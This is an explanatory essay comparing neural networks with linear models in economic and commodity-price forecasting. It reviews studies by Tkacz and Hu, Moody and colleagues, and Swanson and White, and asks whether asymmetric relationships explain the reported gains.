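# Neural networks versus linear models in economic forecasting, and how far asymmetric relationships explain the gains

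## Linear models, neural networks and how forecasts are scored

Economic forecasting estimates future output, inflation, unemployment and similar quantities from existing data. Central banks, finance ministries and companies depend on it because interest rates, budgets and investments take months or years to have an effect. The standard tool is the linear model, which forecasts with a fixed weighted sum of past values and other predictors. Since the early 1990s economists have also tried neural networks, which pass weighted sums of the predictors through curved functions and add up the results. Economists still disagree about whether the curved functions make forecasts more accurate.

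In *Forecasting GDP Growth Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Tkacz and Hu (1999) forecast Canadian output a year ahead, and their best networks had errors 15 to 19 per cent smaller than those of the matching linear models. They attributed the gain to asymmetric relationships, with tight money appearing to slow output more than easy money raised it. Swanson and White (1995) had earlier forecast nine US series in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting* and found little evidence that nonlinearity helped. More recently, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) got only limited improvements from nonlinearity when they forecast US unemployment in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) reviews research in which one type of network slightly beat simple linear models of US inflation and did about as well as a better linear model.

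One problem for neural networks is that economic data are scarce. Thirty years of quarterly figures come to 120 observations, and Tkacz and Hu guessed that a network needs around 300 before it improves noticeably on a linear model. Building a network also involves many choices, so two researchers with the same data can get different forecasts. Kock and Teräsvirta (2010), in *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models*, also suggest that if the episodes that call for a nonlinear model are rare, its advantage during them may not show up in an average over all periods. They cite work on US unemployment in which nonlinear models beat a linear one only while unemployment was rising fast.

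### The linear models

An autoregression (AR) forecasts a series from its own past. With p past values it reads

y(t) = a + b₁y(t−1) + b₂y(t−2) + … + bₚy(t−p) + e(t)

where y(t) is, say, inflation in quarter t, a is a constant, the b's are weights and e(t) is the error. The forecaster picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. An exact formula gives them, so everyone who starts from the same data ends with the same model. An autoregression with four lags, which has five weights, was still among the models in *LGB+* (2026), a recent road test of forecasting methods.

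A regression on leading indicators uses other series that tend to move before the one of interest:

y(t) = a + b₁x₁(t−m) + … + bⱼxⱼ(t−m) + e(t)

Here m is the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast is. A common indicator is the yield spread, the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate. Tkacz and Hu fitted this equation to Canadian data for 1968 to 1998 with the spread as the only indicator, and got growth over four quarters = 2.61 + 0.81 × the spread a year earlier. With a spread of plus one percentage point, the equation forecasts growth of 3.4 per cent, and with a spread of minus one, 1.8 per cent. Because the model is linear, a one-point change in the spread always moves the forecast by 0.81 points, whether the spread rises or falls.

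ARIMA, the usual benchmark for a single series, extends the autoregression. The forecaster first takes differences, w(t) = y(t) − y(t−1), to remove a trend, and then lets past forecast errors enter beside past values. The simplest full version is

w(t) = c + φw(t−1) + e(t) + θe(t−1)

with weights φ and θ. Longer versions add more lags of both kinds, and seasonal ones add lags from the same month or quarter of the previous year.

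### From a weighted sum to a network

A neural network starts from the same ingredient as a regression, a weighted sum of the predictors plus a constant. Call this sum u. The network then puts u through a curved function, most often (in the older economic studies) the logistic function:

G(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The graph of G is a flattened S between 0 and 1. G(−2) is 0.12, G(0) is 0.50, G(2) is 0.88 and G(4) is 0.98, so the curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. A hidden unit is one such function with its own set of weights. The network has several hidden units side by side. It multiplies the output of each by a further weight and adds up the results to get the forecast.

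Tkacz and Hu explain hidden units in economic terms. Interest rates affect output partly through investment, and a hidden unit can represent an intermediate variable like this without anyone having to name or measure it.

Many economists add direct links from the predictors to the output. Swanson and White used this form:

f(x) = x′k + Σⱼ lⱼ G(x′pⱼ)

The list x holds the predictors and a 1 for the constant. The term x′k is their weighted sum, with weights k. Each hidden unit j has weights pⱼ on the predictors and a weight lⱼ on its result. Without the hidden units, only x′k remains, which is a linear regression, so the linear model is a special case of the network. A network without direct links can still approximate a straight line by keeping u close to zero, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. For example, G(0.2) is 0.5498, and the tangent at u = 0 gives 0.55.

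Tkacz and Hu in effect concluded from this nesting that networks should forecast "at least as accurately" as linear models. This is true for the data used to choose the weights, because extra flexibility cannot worsen the best attainable fit. But only out-of-sample forecasts matter here, meaning forecasts of observations not used to fit or choose the model, and the conclusion does not follow for them.

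### What universal approximation promises

Much of the enthusiasm for neural networks comes from a theorem. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved that a network with one layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, given enough units. Some network can therefore closely approximate the true relationship between interest rates and output, whatever its shape.

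The theorem does not establish how many units are needed or whether anyone can find the right weights from data. It also concerns an exact function, whereas economic series are full of noise. Hornik and colleagues listed poor learning, too few units and a noisy relationship as the possible causes of failure. Macroeconomists usually face a noisy relationship, and often face all three problems.

The same paper also shows that n hidden units are enough to reproduce n distinct data points exactly. A network with fifty hidden units can therefore match fifty quarters of growth, including the effects of strikes and measurement errors, and still be useless for forecasting the fifty-first. Fleuret makes the same point in his lecture notes, *Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, where he explains that a larger hidden layer can make the error on the training data as low as one wants, but the theorem does not cover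 the error on new data.

### Counting weights

A neural network's flexibility requires more weights than a linear regression has. With J predictors, each hidden unit has J weights and a constant, plus one weight on its result, and the output has its own constant. A network with K hidden units and no direct links therefore has K(J + 2) + 1 weights, counting the constants. With three predictors and two hidden units, that is 11 weights, against 4 in the regression. Direct links add one weight per predictor, which brings the total to 14 and matches the formula for this kind of model in Medeiros and Teräsvirta (2001), *Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks*.

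With modern data sets, the number of weights grows quickly. Chi and colleagues used 130 monthly predictors from FRED-MD, a public panel of US economic series. A network with one layer of eight units needs 1,057 weights for that many predictors, and their first training sample, which ended in January 1980, had about 240 months. The network in *LGB+* has three layers of 400 units, so it has 320,000 weights between those layers alone.

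### Training and overfitting

No formula gives the best weights for a network, so the computer has to search for them. It starts from random weights, measures the squared errors, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the errors, and repeats. Tkacz and Hu sometimes needed several hundred thousand passes through their data, and the search sometimes got stuck on a plateau and went on indefinitely. Because the starting weights are random, two runs on the same data can end with different weights and give slightly different forecasts. Careful researchers therefore repeat the training from several starting points and average the forecasts or report how much they vary.

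Some differences between runs are harmless. Swapping two hidden units does not change the forecast, and neither does flipping the signs inside a unit and adjusting the other weights to match, so a network with two units has eight equivalent sets of weights. But a run can also settle on a poor solution. Medeiros and Teräsvirta try to avoid this by adding hidden units one at a time, choosing starting values from a grid, and stopping when a statistical test does not support adding another unit.

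Even a successful search can produce a model that overfits, meaning that it matches the noise in its training data along with the pattern. Swanson and White noted that a network with five hidden units would typically have more weights than they had observations, and would fit the training data almost perfectly but have "disastrous performance out-of-sample". Researchers can limit overfitting by using few units, or by stopping the training early, once errors on data kept out of the training no longer fall. *LGB+* combines early stopping with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units (a fifth, in this case) at each training step.

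Or they can use regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The computer then minimizes

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

At λ = 0 there is no penalty. As λ grows, the weights shrink toward zero and the forecast approaches a constant, which is steady but makes no use of the predictors. The best value lies somewhere in between and has to be chosen using the data.

A linear regression can use the same penalty. If a penalized network with 130 predictors beats an unpenalized autoregression, the gain may come entirely from the predictors or the penalty, so that comparison alone cannot show whether nonlinearity helped. Chi and colleagues separated the effects of the penalty and nonlinearity by allowing the number of hidden layers to fall to zero, which makes the network linear. They found that the penalty was essential and nonlinearity was of little use.

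### Samples and windows

Choosing the number of units or the size of λ by looking at the final results would make the test unreliable. Researchers usually divide the data into a training sample for setting the weights, a validation sample for choosing between versions of the model, and a test sample used only at the end. Chi and colleagues validated on forecasts for 1980 to 1999 and tested on the years from 2000. Tkacz and Hu had only 30 years of quarterly data and used no validation sample. Researchers with small data sets often have to do this, but some of the settings they choose may then suit the test period by luck.

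A forecaster in 1995 has more data than one in 1985, so researchers must decide whether and how to update their models during the test period. With a fixed window, the researcher trains the model once and uses it for the whole period. With an expanding window, the researcher retrains it as new data arrive and keeps all the old data. A rolling window also adds new data but drops the oldest observations, which helps if the economy has changed but wastes information if it has not. In Swanson and White's US data, the longest rolling windows nearly always did best, which suggests that the relationships were fairly stable. Comparisons can also be unfair if only one model is retrained, because a linear model updated every quarter has an advantage over a network that still uses its 1985 weights.

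Statistical offices revise economic data for years after publishing them. Real-time data are the figures available when the forecast would have been made. Swanson and White trained their models on first-reported figures only. Chi and colleagues kept future months out of their training samples but did not allow for revisions, so their models had somewhat cleaner data than a forecaster would have had at the time.

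### Forecasting several periods ahead

A year-ahead forecast from quarterly data can be recursive or direct. A recursive forecast predicts the next quarter, treats that prediction as data to predict the quarter after, and so on up to four quarters ahead. A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, so one model predicts the value four quarters ahead from today's data.

Feeding the average prediction back into a model gives the right average at the next step if the model is linear, but not if it is curved. Suppose next quarter's u is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Its average is 2, and G(2) is 0.88, but the average of G(0) and G(4) is 0.74. Forecasters using curved models therefore simulate many possible paths and average the outcomes, which is more work.

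Recursive forecasts from networks can also explode. Kock and Teräsvirta generated 100 artificial series from a network with two hidden units, fitted new networks to them, and compared the errors with those of the true model. With one fitting method, direct forecasts five steps ahead had errors 1.12 times as large as the true model's, while recursive forecasts had errors 181 times as large because a few of them exploded. Kock and Teräsvirta then replaced implausible forecasts with the last observed value, which Swanson and White had called an insanity filter. This reversed the ranking, as the recursive figure fell to 1.52 and the direct one rose to 1.93. The direct forecasts got worse because the last observed value is a bad guess for a series that moves in cycles.

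### Scoring the forecasts

The most common score is the root mean squared error (RMSE). With F for the forecast, A for the actual value and n forecasts,

RMSE = √[ Σ(F − A)² / n ]

The mean squared error (MSE) is the RMSE before the square root is taken. Studies report either, and the same improvement is a much larger percentage in MSE. In one pair of Tkacz and Hu's models, the RMSE fell from 2.042 percentage points for the regression to 1.645 for the network, a cut of 19 per cent. The corresponding MSEs are 4.17 and 2.71, a cut of 35 per cent. Similarly, a 50 per cent cut in MSE is only a 29 per cent cut in RMSE.

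Relative RMSE divides a model's RMSE by a benchmark's, so a value below 1 means the model beat the benchmark. How far below 1 it falls depends partly on which benchmark is used. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) uses a random walk, which forecasts no change, and every model of GDP growth scores between 0.64 and 0.77. For inflation at the shortest horizon, a penalized linear regression scores 0.74 and a nonlinear method that combines decision trees scores 0.86. A neural network that scored 0.75 there would clearly beat the random walk, but this would not show that nonlinearity helps, because the linear regression does about as well. Theil's U, another ratio used in the older papers, also depends on the benchmark. Swanson and White divide by the RMSE of a no-change forecast, while Tkacz and Hu's formula in effect uses a forecast of zero growth as the benchmark.

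The confusion rate is the share of forecasts that get the direction of change wrong. It can rank models differently from the RMSE. In the Canadian pair with the 19 per cent gain, the network had a lower RMSE than the regression but a slightly higher confusion rate, 0.36 against 0.34.

Since test samples often hold only 40 or 50 quarters, one model may also win by chance. The Diebold–Mariano test checks for this. For each period it takes the difference between the squared errors of the two models, d(t) = e₁(t)² − e₂(t)². It then divides the average difference by its standard error:

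DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

V measures how much the differences vary. If the two models are equally accurate, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 occur about 5% of the time. In the Canadian example d̄ is 4.17 − 2.71 = 1.46, so the gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if its standard error is below about 0.75.

The test's main weakness is that V is hard to estimate. Year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters have three quarters in common, so one surprise causes errors in several forecasts in a row, and V has to include the correlations between neighbouring errors. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, showed that the standard estimate of V is frequently negative in samples of realistic size. A variance cannot be negative, so the test then gives no result.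 Several of the large gains for networks come from year-ahead forecasts over short test samples, the conditions in which this problem arises.

### Nonlinear and asymmetric

A relationship is nonlinear if the effect of a predictor depends on its level or on other predictors. It is asymmetric if, in addition, a rise and an equal fall have effects of different size. Many relationships are nonlinear without being asymmetric. Kock and Teräsvirta describe a model in which the economy behaves the same way at both extremes of some variable's range but differently near the middle. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2026), in *Are there asymmetries in euro area monetary policy transmission?*, likewise distinguish whether the effect of a policy change depends on its sign, its size or the state of the economy. A network can capture any of these patterns, so a gain over a linear model is not by itself evidence of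 asymmetry.

A single hidden unit can produce either kind of curve. We can compare two units that use the yield spread as their only predictor, one with no constant and one with a constant of 2.

| Yield spread | G(spread) | G(spread + 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

In the middle column, a two-point fall or rise from zero moves the result by 0.38. The response is curved but symmetric. In the right-hand column, the fall subtracts 0.38 and the rise adds only 0.10, so the response is steep on the negative side and almost flat on the positive side. The constant causes this difference between the columns. Asymmetry also depends on the starting point, and the unit in the middle column is equally asymmetric around a spread of +2. Zero is the natural starting point here because Tkacz and Hu compared negative with positive spreads.

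Even a strong asymmetry of this kind can easily improve RMSE very little when a forecaster takes it into account. Suppose the lopsided unit has an output weight of 6, so that a spread of −2 lowers growth by 2.3 points and a spread of +2 raises it by 0.6. Suppose also that the three spreads occur equally often and that growth contains unpredictable noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the size of the errors in the Canadian study. The best straight line misses the curve by 0.3 to 0.6 points, which gives the linear model an RMSE of 2.04, compared with 2.00 for the true curve. The gain is only 2 per cent, although the asymmetry is almost four to one. For a curve of the same shape to yield a gain of 19 per cent, a spread of −2 would have to lower growth by more than 8 points. These figures would change if the test period had a different mix of spreads.

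## Kohzadi and colleagues and the first reports of large gains

Some of the largest early gains for neural networks came in forecasting farm prices. Markets produce these prices every day, so researchers had far more observations than they would have had for quarterly output. Between 1994 and 1996, Nowrouz Kohzadi, Milton Boyd, Iebeling Kaastra and Bahman Kermanshahi wrote three papers comparing networks with ARIMA models. Tkacz and Hu later cited the corn paper when they applied networks to Canadian output.

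### Corn, cattle and wheat

In *Neural Networks for Forecasting*, Kohzadi, Boyd and colleagues (1995) introduced economists to neural networks and used one to forecast corn futures, which are contracts for later delivery. According to Tkacz and Hu, the network's forecast error was 18 to 40 per cent lower than that of an ARIMA model. They attribute the range to "different forecasting performance criteria" but do not name them.

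The size of the gain depends heavily on what those criteria were. If both figures refer to the MSE, the RMSE was only 9 to 23 per cent lower. If 40 per cent is a cut in RMSE, the gain was about twice the largest in the Canadian study.

A single set of forecasts can produce a range this wide, depending on the error measure. Gonzalez (2000), in *Neural Networks for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, forecast Canadian GDP growth one quarter ahead with a network and a linear regression that used the same predictors. Over ten quarters the network's MSE was 40 per cent lower, which works out to a 23 per cent lower RMSE. Its average absolute error was 23 per cent lower and its Theil coefficient 20 per cent lower. In the corn figures, 40 per cent could likewise be the reduction in MSE and 18 per cent the reduction in some measure that does not square the errors, but this is a guess.

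Gonzalez also tested whether the gain could be due to chance. By the Diebold–Mariano test, two equally accurate models would show a difference in MSE at least this large with probability 0.24, and three other tests gave probabilities of 0.20 or more. So even a 40 per cent cut in MSE can be weak evidence of better accuracy if the test period is short.

The work on cattle and wheat used monthly prices from 1950 to 1990. The team presented a first version at a conference as Kohzadi, Boyd and colleagues (1994), *Forecasting Livestock Prices with an Artificial Neural Network versus Linear Time Series*, and published the full comparison as Boyd, Kermanshahi and colleagues (1996), *A comparison of artificial neural network and time series models for forecasting*. According to Lakkakula in *Time Series Versus Causal Forecasting*, the network had a lower MSE than ARIMA and caught more turning points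 for both prices. Lakkakula does not say how much lower the MSE was. Turning points are the months when a price stops rising and starts to fall, or the reverse. They matter to a farmer deciding when to sell, and a model with a low average error can still miss most of them.

ARIMA is a narrow benchmark because it uses only a price's own history. A grain trader also knows about stocks, harvests and exchange rates, and a linear regression could use all of these. If a network beats ARIMA, this shows at most that past prices contain information that a linear model of those prices misses.

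For cattle, though, the benchmark was narrow but not weak. Harris and Leuthold (1985), in *A comparison of alternative forecasting techniques for livestock prices*, had compared five econometric and time-series methods for forecasting live cattle and hog prices. ARMA, which is ARIMA without differencing, had the lowest RMSE for cattle, while no method was clearly best for hogs. The models with the lowest RMSE were not always the best at predicting turning points.

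### Flexibility as the explanation

The case for using a network on these prices rested on its flexibility, not on asymmetry. In *Application of Box-Jenkins*, Singh and Mishra (2015), whose network beat ARIMA on groundnut oil prices in Mumbai, make the usual argument that ARIMA assumes a linear structure, which is often wrong, while a network does not need that assumption. They cite the cattle and wheat article among earlier examples.

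Wei and Leuthold (1998), in *Long Agricultural Futures Prices*, found independent evidence that farm prices are nonlinear in some way, using 21.5 years of futures prices for corn, soybeans, wheat, hogs, coffee and sugar. But they point out that three quite different processes could produce this evidence: ARCH, in which large price movements tend to follow large movements; long memory, in which the effect of a shock fades very slowly; and chaos, in which an exact rule generates movements that look random.

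Basic ARCH helps predict how much a price will move but not whether it will go up or down, so it gives a network no advantage in RMSE. A statistical test can therefore find strong nonlinearity in a price that a network forecasts no better than ARIMA. Cromwell, in *Chaotic price dynamics of agricultural commodities*, found that ARCH and its extension GARCH explained part of the nonlinearity in monthly prices of bananas, beef, coffee, soybeans, wool and wheat from 1960 to 1994. Networks did better than these models in some cases.

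### Other studies of commodity prices

Most other comparisons also favour networks, though often on some measures and not others. Before Kohzadi's team published, Snyder, Sweat and colleagues (1992) reported in *Developing neural networks to forecast agricultural commodity prices* that networks beat the best traditional method at forecasting weekly cattle prices four, eight and twelve weeks ahead, and daily corn prices ten trading days ahead.

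Holens (1997), in *Forecasting and selling futures using ARIMA models and a neural network*, also traded on the forecasts. With weekly data for two futures contracts, the network had a lower error than ARIMA but was about equally good at predicting turning points. Both models lost money, although the network lost less per trade. Holens suggests the trading rule may have been unsuitable, or that the network was overfitting.

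In *An investigation and comparison of artificial neural network and time series models*, Zou, Xia and colleagues (2007) found that combining ARIMA with a neural network gave the lowest errors for Chinese wheat prices and was significantly more accurate than either method alone. The network by itself did best on turning points and profit. If the network had already captured everything in the ARIMA forecast, adding ARIMA should not have helped.

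In *Choosing Forecasting Model for Livestock Products Prices* (2013), which covers beef, sheep meat, milk and wool, ARIMA was better than the neural network at forecasting nominal prices but worse for real prices, which exclude general inflation. A possible reason is that inflation gives nominal prices an upward trend. ARIMA removes a trend by differencing, but the curved functions in a network level off, so a network trained on undifferenced prices has trouble predicting prices above those in its training data.

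Other studies suggest that extra information may matter more than the type of model. In *Corn cash price forecasting with neural networks*, Xu and Zhang (2021) used daily prices from nearly 500 US markets and found that adding futures prices improved their networks' forecasts. They report high accuracy one day ahead, but prices usually move little in a day, so a forecast of no change would also look accurate.

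Lakkakula compared two kinds of network for forecasting soybean and corn syrup prices, one using only past prices and the other using outside predictors. The network with outside predictors had smaller errors, but the one using only past prices caught more turning points. However, the soybean network used the oil price and the dollar index from the same month as the price it was predicting, which a forecaster would not have had in advance. Lakkakula also chose the final models by their errors in the test period, which makes the reported errors too low. Gonzalez lists this second problem among the common faults of the early literature.

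Even a reliable gain for corn or cattle would be weak evidence about GDP or inflation. Traders who spot a predictable pattern in corn futures will tend to remove it by trading on it, so whatever remains may be slight or short-lived. Nobody can trade GDP this way, and it moves slowly and adds up millions of separate decisions. The farm-price studies also had much more data, with 492 months each for cattle and wheat compared with 120 quarters in the Canadian study.

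### US industrial production

Moody, Levin and Rehfuss (1993) had already reported a large gain for a macroeconomic series. In *Predicting the U.S. Index of Industrial Production*, they forecast the growth of industrial output over the next one, two, three, six, nine and twelve months. They trained every model on data from January 1950 to December 1979 and tested it on data from January 1980 to January 1990.

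They were compared with three simple forecasts. The first was the average growth rate in the training years. The second was an autoregression with 14 lags, which forecast the longer horizons recursively. The third was a linear regression for each horizon, with four to six predictors that an automatic procedure picked from 30 candidates. The candidates were five filtered versions of each of six variables: the index of leading indicators, housing starts, the money supply, the S&P 500 and two interest-rate variables.

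The networks used the same 30 predictors and came from two programs, neuz and proj, which trained and pruned networks differently. Pruning removes parts of a trained network that do not help it forecast. Moody and colleagues report squared errors, and the table shows them converted to relative RMSE.

| Horizon in months | neuz vs average | neuz vs autoregression | neuz vs regression | proj vs autoregression |
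|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Both networks beat all three simple forecasts at every horizon. The paper's headline figure is a 28 to 43 per cent cut in squared errors relative to the average, using whichever network did better at each horizon. This is equivalent to a 15 to 24 per cent cut in RMSE.

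The gains over the regression were largest from six months on, where neuz had errors 27 to 30 per cent smaller, but the regression was a poor benchmark at these horizons. At six and nine months its RMSE was 12 per cent larger than that of the simple average, which used none of the 30 predictors.

Moody and colleagues give three possible reasons for this failure: nonlinearity, poor extrapolation, and spurious regressions, in which predictors match the training data by coincidence. They consider nonlinearity likely because the networks did so well, but the other two reasons would also favour the networks. US interest rates in the early 1980s went well above their earlier range, and a linear model extends its straight line to any value. A hidden unit's output flattens out at extreme values, which limits the damage even if the true relationship is straight. The neuz networks also had early stopping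 and pruning to guard against coincidences, and both programs used an error measure that gave less weight to outliers. The regression had only automatic selection of predictors, which is itself prone to picking up coincidences.

A penalized linear regression on the same 30 predictors would have distinguished between these explanations, but the study did not include one. Chi and colleagues later made a similar comparison for US unemployment and found that the penalty accounted for most of the gain.

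The difference between the two networks also suggests that training mattered a great deal. At nine months neuz beat the autoregression by 16 per cent and proj beat it by only 3 per cent, although both were nonlinear and had the same predictors available. Moody (1995), in *Economic Forecasting*, reports a more direct test, in which 11 networks per horizon were trained with and without the kind of pruning used in neuz. Pruning gave statistically significant improvements at six, nine and twelve months, the three horizons at which neuz had its largest leads over proj.

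The comparison with the autoregression has a different weakness, since the networks had 30 predictors and the autoregression had only past output. Gonzalez criticizes other early studies for giving the network more predictors than its rivals, but counts this one among the more rigorous. The predictors may also have benefited from hindsight. Moody notes that the government had changed the components of the leading index several times, and a version revised after 1980 would reflect knowledge that a forecaster in 1980 did not have.

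The test period is also short for forecasts of annual growth. It has 121 months, but twelve-month growth rates overlap, so it covers only about ten separate years. Moody and colleagues called the results preliminary and gave no significance tests.

This overlap was a bigger problem in a follow-up study by Utans, Moody and colleagues (1995), *Selection for Neural Networks*, which forecast twelve-month growth using a network with three hidden units and 48 candidate predictors. To measure each predictor's importance, they replaced it with its average and recorded how much the training error rose. They then removed the least useful predictors step by step, retraining each time, until 13 remained, which cut the number of weights from 151 to 46. The smaller network had a lower test error. But they had drawn the 120 test months at random from 1950 to 1989, so most had close neighbours in the training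 data. The network could do well by reproducing growth from a month earlier or later, which a real forecaster cannot do.

By 1995 Moody had concluded from this line of work that the nonlinearity networks find in macroeconomic series "tends to be mild". He attributed this to noisy data and short samples, which favour simpler models and make any curve hard to estimate. He still held that networks often beat standard linear models. But if the nonlinearity is mild, much of a 27 to 30 per cent advantage over a regression has to come from something else, such as the pruning or the regression's failure at long horizons.

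## Swanson and White: nine US series forecast in real time

Swanson and White designed their study of nine US series to separate the effect of reselecting predictors from the effect of a network's hidden units. A comparison of two models is unfair if only one is retrained or only one has its predictors reselected. A network whose predictors are reselected every quarter has an advantage over a linear model whose predictors stay the same for ten years, even when the true relationship is linear. Swanson and White circulated the study in March 1995, revised it in April 1996 and published it in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 1997.

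### Data and test period

The nine series are nominal and real gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP), consumption, corporate profits, industrial production, the yield on top-rated corporate bonds, the change in business inventories, net exports and unemployment. The quarterly data run from 1960 to the third quarter of 1993. To get real-time data, Swanson and White took the first figure printed for each quarter in the monthly *Survey of Current Business*. The 1995 version uses all the series in levels. The 1996 revision uses growth rates for the first five and evaluates the forecasts against the revised figures available in November 1995.

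The test covers 45 quarters, from the third quarter of 1982 to the third quarter of 1993, with forecasts one and four quarters ahead. Swanson and White refitted every model each quarter on a rolling window. Both versions of the working paper give the window lengths as 42, 58 and 76 quarters in one place and 40, 68 and 76 in another. The fixed linear models in the 1996 results use only windows of 58 or 76 quarters, nearly always 76.

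### The competing forecasts

The simplest forecast is no change from the latest figure. The next simplest comes from a fixed linear model, which uses up to five past values of the series itself and of one or two of the other eight series. Swanson and White chose its predictors using data from before the test period. They kept the same predictors and lags until 1993 but updated the weights every quarter.

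The respecified linear model uses the same pool of predictors but selects from it again every quarter. The network does the same and can then add up to five nonlinear hidden units. Comparing the fixed and respecified linear models shows how much reselection improves the forecasts, and comparing the respecified model with the network shows how much the hidden units add.

The last forecasts in the comparison are the median responses to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of forecasters in business, on Wall Street and at universities. Swanson and White thought the comparison favoured the professionals, who could use any information they liked and had seen the latest revisions. But the models may have had an advantage in timing. The professionals had to reply soon after the middle of the quarter, before its figures came out, whereas the models seem to have used the first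 published figure for that quarter.

One quarter ahead, the networks had a lower MSE than the professionals on all nine series, but so did the respecified linear models. The fixed linear models beat the professionals on eight series, and the no-change forecast beat them on seven.

### Adding predictors, then hidden units

With 15 candidate predictors and five hidden units, a full network would have 101 weights and at most 76 quarters of data to set them. Swanson and White therefore built their networks up from nothing, using the Schwarz criterion to decide when to stop:

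SIC = log s² + p × log(n)/n

Here s² is the average squared error within the window, p is the number of weights and n is the number of quarters. A lower value is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second is a penalty for each extra weight.

The procedure starts with a linear regression and adds predictors one at a time for as long as the criterion improves. It then freezes the linear weights and adds a hidden unit, again connecting predictors to it one at a time. If the unit improves the criterion, the procedure adds another, up to five. It repeats the whole search each quarter. The respecified linear model comes from the same procedure, stopped before the first hidden unit.

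With 76 quarters of data, the penalty requires each extra weight to cut the average squared error by about 5.5 per cent. A hidden unit with a constant, one predictor and an output weight adds three weights, so it has to cut the error by about 16 per cent. Because the linear weights are frozen, it can do this only by explaining some of the errors left by the linear regression. Averaged over the nine series, the networks used hidden units in only 2 per cent of the one-quarter forecasts and 15 per cent of the four-quarter forecasts, and were linear regressions in the rest.

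The true relationships could still have been nonlinear. In the earlier example with the yield spread, allowing for an asymmetry of almost four to one lowered the RMSE by 2 per cent and therefore the MSE by about 4 per cent, far too little to justify a hidden unit here. In the 1995 version, none of the 45 networks forecasting real GNP a year ahead included a hidden unit, although they could use past bond yields. A very large asymmetry in the effect of bond yields would probably have led some of them to include one, but a moderate asymmetry could easily have gone unnoticed. The bond yield is also a cruder measure of tight money than the yield spread.

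### Forecast errors

Nine series at two horizons give 18 cases. In the 1996 results, the fixed linear model had the lowest MSE in six, the no-change forecast in five, the respecified linear model in four, the network in two and the professionals in one. Cases where the network had no hidden units are counted here as wins for the linear model. Both of the network's wins were for net exports. One quarter ahead, its MSE was only 0.1 per cent lower than the respecified linear model's, and the study's summary table lists that case as a win for the linear model.

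The table shows relative RMSE, calculated from the 1996 results. The last column gives the share of year-ahead forecasts for which the network used hidden units.

| Series | Respecified vs fixed, 1 quarter | Network vs respecified, 1 quarter | Respecified vs fixed, 4 quarters | Network vs respecified, 4 quarters | Hidden units, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GNP | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0% |
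| Real GNP | 0.87 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Consumption | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Corporate profits | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Industrial production | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Bond yield | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 47% |
| Inventories | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2% |
| Net exports | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 62% |
| Unemployment | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 22% |

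In ten of the 18 cases, the networks never used a hidden unit. In the other eight, hidden units lowered the error in four and raised it in four.

The worst result was for real GNP one quarter ahead. The network used hidden units in four of these 45 forecasts (9 per cent), and its MSE was almost 50 per cent higher than the respecified linear model's. If the two models' other 41 forecasts were identical, as the procedure implies, each of those four added on average about five times the linear model's typical squared error. The mean absolute error was almost the same for both models, which also suggests a few large misses.

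The network's best result was a 6 per cent cut in RMSE for net exports a year ahead. But data revisions distorted this series more than any other. The RMSE of a no-change forecast was more than four times as large with first-reported figures as with revised ones at one quarter ahead, and more than twice as large at a year ahead. The network may have captured a real nonlinear relationship in trade, or it may have partly offset a pattern in the revisions.

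Swanson and White ran Diebold–Mariano tests only against the professionals, so they did not test whether any difference between the networks and the linear models was due to chance. The networks' MSE one quarter ahead was significantly lower than the professionals' for the bond yield, inventories and net exports. The no-change forecast also beat the professionals significantly on two of these three series.

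### Adaptivity and nonlinearity

In forecasts of net exports a year ahead, the MSE was 7,254 for the fixed linear model, 5,566 for the respecified linear model and 4,928 for the network. The network's MSE was 32 per cent lower than the fixed model's, but almost three quarters of that reduction came from reselecting the predictors. If Swanson and White had compared only the network and the fixed model, they might well have attributed the whole reduction to nonlinearity.

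The network's MSE for consumption a year ahead was 62 per cent lower than the fixed model's. None of the networks used for these forecasts had a hidden unit, so nonlinearity contributed nothing to the gain.

Sometimes the hidden units make a network's forecasts worse, yet the network still beats the fixed linear model. In the 1995 version, the MSE for real GNP one quarter ahead was 1,805 for the fixed linear model and 1,050 for the network, or 42 per cent lower. The respecified linear model, which has no hidden units, had an even lower MSE of 994.

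Swanson and White concluded that "adaptivity without nonlinearity suffices, for the most part". Their results support the claim about nonlinearity better than the claim about adaptivity. In the 1996 revision, respecification lowered the RMSE for six of the nine series one quarter ahead, but for only three a year ahead. It greatly improved the consumption forecasts but raised the year-ahead error by 29 per cent for industrial production and 15 per cent for real GNP. Reselecting predictors every quarter gives a model more chances to pick up a coincidental relationship, which can do more harm than good if the original predictors were well chosen.

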